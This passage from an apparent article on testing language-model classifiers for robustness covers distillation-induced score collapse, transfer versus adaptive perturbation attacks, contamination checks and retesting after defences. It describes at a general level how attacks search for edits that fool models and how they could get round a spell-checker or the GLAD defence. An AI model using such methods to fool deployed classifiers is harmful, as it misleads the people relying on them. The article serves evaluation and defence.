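In aiXamine's most dramatic result, Llama3.1-8B's classification score fell from 56.9 to 2.6 after distillation from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A similar 14-billion-parameter model based on Qwen scored 7.9.

Deniz and colleagues blame the training method. A smaller "student" model learned to reproduce the text of a larger "teacher", by minimising this loss:

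$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{teacher}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

- $x$ is a prompt, and $y$ is the teacher's reply to it.
- $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student gives to that reply.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the teacher's replies.

The loss falls as the student becomes more certain of the teacher's exact words. The student never gets corrections on its own replies, because the stage that provides them requires both models to use the same list of tokens. Deniz and colleagues argue that the student becomes overconfident, so a small edit can change its answer.

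This theory does not easily explain a score so far below the roughly 47% expected from guessing. To score near zero with readable answers, a model would have to avoid the right label almost every time, which it could do only if it could tell which label was right. If the readable replies were no more accurate than guesses, only about 6% of replies contained a label.

Other scores also point to a format failure. The same distilled model scored 10.0 on SST-2 sentences with typos or a changed style, where guessing would score about 50 and the original Llama scored 79.4. Yet it answered 89.2% of harmless requests, almost the same share as the original Llama, so it was still writing usable replies. Its score fell sharply on tests graded by looking for a particular label.

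One possible cause is the 2,048-token limit, since models trained on R1's output write long chains of reasoning and may have reached it before answering. Another is that the parser couldn't find the label among the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 67.2 and a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from it scored 65.6, so neither problem affects all such models. But the Qwen3 result also counts against the overconfidence theory, which would predict a collapse there too.

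To support their theory, Deniz and colleagues compared the models' internal activations on 50 perturbed SST-2 prompts. The distilled Llama's activations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09 with the original's, compared with 0.83 for a model distilled by another method. However, they measured the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the reply begins. A model about to write out its reasoning would have different activations there from one about to write "positive", even if both had processed the sentence equally well.

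Format failures therefore probably explain most of the collapse, though some loss of robustness may remain. Running the distilled model on clean GLUE items with a longer token limit and counting the unreadable replies could settle the question. If the model also scored close to zero on clean text, the perturbations wouldn't be the cause. A company that needs labels would still have a model that doesn't work, but it should fix the prompt, the parser or the token limit before retraining.

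### Newer models and adaptive attacks

*DecisionRobust* also tested 30 decision models from 2025 and 2026 on a fixed set of 141 perturbed texts. The researchers had made the edits to fool Jev and favoured those that also fooled some of five other models. The table shows accuracy before and after the edits.

| Model | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 97.9% | 27.0% |
| Perplexity Decider 27B | 94.3% | 75.9% |
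| KEV-27B | 92.9% | 69.5% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 91.4% | 77.9% |
| GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M | 49.6% | 46.8% |

GLiNER had the lowest attack success rate, but it got only half of the clean texts right, and OpenAI's model was far more accurate even on perturbed text.

Jev's low score largely results from how the researchers chose the texts, and the other models' scores may overstate their robustness. In a larger pool of label-checked edits, Charmer's examples succeeded 93.1% of the time against Jev, the model Charmer had used to find them, but only 13% to 28% of the time against five others. An attack run directly against OpenAI's model would probably find edits that this fixed set missed.

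Adaptive attacks are also getting by with fewer queries. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attack for a particular target, and needs only the target's outputs. On natural language inference, it reduced accuracy to about 2% or lower within 20 queries. TextFooler averaged 60 queries per text against BERT on a similar task. A label check is especially important when accuracy falls that low.

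Ordinary typos also still lower accuracy. On BoolQ, the yes-or-no task in their study, Zhu and colleagues found that misspelling 10% of words lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 87.8% to 80.3% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 83.4% to 72.3%. Adding filler such as "um" and "you know" changed each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Public examples in the training data

AdvGLUE's answers are public, and aiXamine publishes its prompts and the models' replies, so newer models may have seen them in training, a problem called contamination. It isn't known how much contamination has raised AdvGLUE scores.

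A tester can look for contamination by making new items with the same attacks and label checks, starting from texts written after the model's training data ends. A model may score lower on the new items only because they are harder, so the tester also needs an older model for comparison, ideally one released before the public items.

Suppose a new model gets 88% on the public items and 75% on the new ones, while an older model gets 80% and 78%. The older model's score drops by 2 points and the new model's by 13. Contamination is a plausible reason for the extra 11-point drop, although the new items might also happen to test the new model's weaknesses.

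Some items are worth keeping private for later tests. Sending them to a hosted model reveals them to its provider, so the tester should check whether the provider trains on customers' requests. An adaptive attack produces new texts, but a model may still recognise the originals they were based on.

### Testing again after a defence

A developer who finds a weakness may retrain the model on perturbed examples or add a filter such as a spell-checker. Repeating the original test can make the repair look better than it is. Here is an invented example in which a developer retrains a sentiment model on TextFooler's output:

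| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reviews | 92% | 90% |
| The old TextFooler examples, unchanged | 40% | 85% |
| TextFooler, run again on the new model | 40% | 62% |
| A typo attack, run on each version | 45% | 47% |

The real gain under TextFooler is 22 points, because the attack finds new edits that work when it searches again. Testing only on the old examples makes the problem look nearly solved. Almost none of the gain carries over to other kinds of edit, as the typo attack shows, and clean accuracy has fallen slightly. Both versions should face the same query limit, and someone should check the labels again after each new search.

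If the developer uses a defence other than retraining, the attack should also take it into account. For example, if the developer adds a spell-checker, the attack can search for misspellings that the checker turns into the wrong word. Spell-checking has limits even without an attacker. Zhu and colleagues found that neither spell-checking nor asking another model to repair the text consistently restored the accuracy lost to typos.

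*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) presents GLAD, a defence that still needs this kind of test. To protect a classifier that checks claims against retrieved passages, GLAD looks for false passages that stand out from the others. The researchers generated the false passages without knowledge of the defence, which they call "the easier setting". They note that an attacker who knew about GLAD could copy the vocabulary of the genuine passages, and they call testing this the most pressing next step.

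A fixed set is still useful for comparing two versions of a model, since both receive the same texts. *JevAdvBench* compared a two-billion-parameter model before and after extra reinforcement learning, using 4,380 edited items that were valid tests of both versions. The attack success rate was 45.7% for both versions, and the 95% interval for the difference was −0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. The researchers had made these edits against Jev, so the result shows that the training didn't fix these particular failures, but not how either version would do against an attack designed for it.
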